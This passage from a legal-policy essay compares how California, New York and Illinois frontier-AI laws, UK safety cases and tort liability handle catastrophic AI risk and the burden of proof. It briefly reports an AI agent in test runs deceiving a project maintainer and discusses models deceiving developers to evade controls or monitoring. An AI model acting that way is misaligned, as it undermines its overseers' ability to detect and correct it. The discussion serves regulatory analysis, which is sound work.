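Most of the duties in California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, do not depend on whether a model is dangerous. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report certain incidents.

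*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could get in a similar form elsewhere, much as *Porter* excludes everyday risk. But other foundation models don't count as "elsewhere", so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives similar ones.

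These words matter less than one might expect in a case about the framework. Suppose the London company offers a large enough model in California and has promised an uplift trial before each release. If it skips the trial, the state's attorney general has to prove only that the company made the promise and didn't run the trial. Testimony from the company's expert that biological misuse is a fantasy would not affect the case. The weakness is that the company writes its own promises. SB 53 requires it to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards but does not set a minimum level of safety, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

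The definition matters more when the attorney general alleges a false statement. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. If the company announced that its model carried no such risk, the attorney general would have to show that this was untrue or misleading, so the experts would have to argue about the danger after all. The company would also escape liability if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. It would be far easier to prove that the company lied about something definite, such as whether it had tested the model.

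The duty to report incidents also depends on the definition. A "critical safety incident" usually requires harm that has already happened, such as death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The most serious of AISI's July runs probably would not qualify, because the agent deceived the maintainer of a public project, not its own developer, and did no known harm. A developer that saw the same behaviour internally could therefore argue that it had no duty to report it.

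Employees face an easier test. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports such a danger to the attorney general doesn't have to be right. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Her documents might later give a prosecutor the evidence that outside experts lacked.

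SB 53 doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of annual revenue under the EU's rules would cost the same company $600 million.

### New York's repealed ban and Illinois's audits

New York briefly had a law that would have raised the question in *Porter* directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek an injunction, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

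To enforce the ban, the attorney general would have had to prove the risk, though only to the civil standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls New York's original test narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. In the bill, that condition applied only where another person inflicted the harm, so misuse would have been harder to prove than loss of control. The condition would have protected the developer in a case about a terrorist but not in one about an AI agent acting alone.

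The governor signed this bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and on 27 March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and no longer includes the ban. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

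The amended act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but nothing in those provisions requires the company to show that its model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to assess whether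 the developer has substantially complied with its duties and how good its internal controls are. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had faithfully followed a weak framework. But the auditor would see unredacted documents, and the attorney general could ask for the audit report.

| Measure | What the authority has to show | Does it have to show a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| UK prohibition notice, on appeal | A risk of serious personal injury when the inspector served it | Yes |
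| UK prosecution for breaking a notice | The company carried on with the activity | No |
| EU request for mitigation | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Yes, but short of proof |
| EU systemic-risk presumption | More than 10^25 operations in training | No, but the provider may rebut it |
| California, New York and Illinois: broken framework | The company's promise and the breach | No |
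| The same states: false statement about catastrophic risk | The statement was materially false or misleading | Sometimes |
| The same states: unreported incident | The incident met the legal definition | Usually actual harm, sometimes increased risk |
| New York's original ban (repealed) | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |

### Making the developer prove its case

The duties that apply whether or not a model is dangerous are easy to enforce, but a company can meet all of them and still release a model that many experts fear. A legislature that wanted to prevent this could require the company to get permission before release. Britain does this for nuclear sites, and medicines regulators do it for new drugs. The regulator refuses permission if the applicant can't produce enough evidence of safety.

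Chevron's installation was subject to such a system. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe. Britain then made it an offence to run an offshore installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

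In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI developer could argue that its model is safe. The developer might say that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. A fourth argument, for the future, relies on the advice of AI systems that people already trust. AISI's component tests for self-replication would support the first argument, but only until a new model passed the steps that earlier ones had failed.

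Some numbers show how much the burden of proof matters. Take the earlier figures of 20% for *w* and 5% for *a*, the chance of catastrophe if the alarmed expert is right, and treat the 5% as a yearly chance. A jury would acquit, but a licensing authority would look at the product, which is 1% a year. If it borrowed HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the developer would be asking for permission to run 50 times the tolerable risk. It could persuade the authority that *w* was really no more than

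0.0002 / 0.05 = 0.4%

or leave *w* alone and add enough safeguards to cut *a* to 0.1%. The second seems more achievable, because a developer can improve its safeguards but can't end a scientific dispute by itself.

Opponents would reply that no developer can honestly support an estimate as precise as 0.1%, so requiring a licence on these terms would amount to a ban. They have a point while the science is this poor. A regulator could accept a well-supported argument instead of a number, but it would then need another way to treat applicants consistently. Licensing also tends to favour established companies that can afford the paperwork, and some developers might move to countries that don't require a licence.

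Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. An AI developer with a clean record might make the same assumption, so the regulator would need enough expertise to question the developer's safety case and run its own tests.

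### Suing after the disaster

A legislature could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Nobody would have to argue about whether the harm was fanciful, because it would already have happened. Victims would still have to prove that a particular model contributed to it. They would also need an ordinary claim such as negligence, because New York's amended act and Illinois's engrossed bill both say that they create no private right to sue.

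The larger weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. The law professor Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Let *H* be the harm, *A* the company's assets, and Δ the amount by which a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of disaster. For society, the safeguard is worth up to Δ × *H* a year. When *H* is larger than *A*, a company that thinks only about what it might have to pay will value the safeguard at no more than Δ × *A* a year.

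Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets could cause a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $50 billion a year to society, but only $250 million a year to the company, because it can't lose more than its assets. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, the company would turn it down, although society would gain fifty times that amount. If the company thought the disaster was science fiction, it would not spend even $250 million. The very worst disasters might also leave nobody alive to sue the company.

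Liability still discourages smaller harms, and some of the precautions developers take against those would also help against large ones. A developer that expects to pay for every hospital its agents disrupt has a reason to monitor those agents closely. Legislators could strengthen this effect by making developers buy insurance. American nuclear operators have to carry private insurance and share the cost of a serious accident, but in return the law caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion.

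Gabriel Weil, another law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for some of the larger risk while it still had the money, which is a clever answer to the asset problem. The court would have a real incident to consider, but it would still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, so the company could again call that part of the claim speculative.

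### How much evidence should come first

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a demand for strong evidence can become a reason to do nothing. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful. With AI, the companies that regulation would restrict hold much of the evidence, and researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before than unprecedented ones. Casper and his colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

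Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on getting the evidence right in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want rules to be based on scientific understanding rather than hype, because a rule written for the wrong danger can use up money and attention without making anyone safer. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more openness from developers, monitoring of harm and legal protection for independent researchers. The two papers therefore support many of the same laws, and both are compatible with SB 53. They differ more in emphasis, since Bommasani and colleagues focus more on the risk of acting on bad information and the other paper focuses more on the risk of delay.

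The argument about delay is stronger for AI than for rusty stairs. Corrosion changes little in the eleven months it may take to get an expert's report. If the cyber abilities that AISI measures doubled every 4.7 months, as it estimated in February 2026, they would grow about fivefold in that time. By the time a tribunal had good evidence about one model, people would be using a much more capable one.

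A regulator could deal with this by asking for less evidence when a measure costs less. If a measure costs *C*, and would prevent expected harm worth *B* if the alarmed expert is right, it is worth ordering when

*w* > *C* / *B*

A £10 million test that would prevent £1 billion of expected harm is worth ordering once *w* passes 1%. A £600 million recall with the same benefit would be worth ordering only if *w* were above 60%. Because anyone can invent a huge *B*, the regulator would still need some scientific support for the danger before making this calculation, as *Pfizer* requires.

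This reasoning should not decide whom a court punishes. If courts convicted developers at a *w* of 10% and the estimates were accurate, nine in ten of those convicted would have exposed nobody to the alleged danger. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), a criminal case about public nuisance, the House of Lords held that the law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids before they act. A developer can check whether it has filed a report or crossed a compute threshold, but it can't know which theory of AI behaviour a jury will prefer. If guessing wrong were a crime, a developer might hold back a useful medical model that endangered no one.

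Defenders of a lower threshold could answer that safety law already punishes people for misjudging risks, and that Parliament chose broad duties because nobody can list every danger in advance. But an employer who is unsure about a scaffold can consult an engineer who knows how scaffolds collapse, while an AI developer has fewer experts to ask, and they may disagree.

Legislators could reduce that uncertainty without lowering the criminal threshold. New York's original act required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after withdrawing a model. The amended act dropped that requirement. If Britain adopted a similar rule and also made developers keep a working copy of each released version, experts could test the London company's March model years later, just as Chevron's expert tested the gratings.
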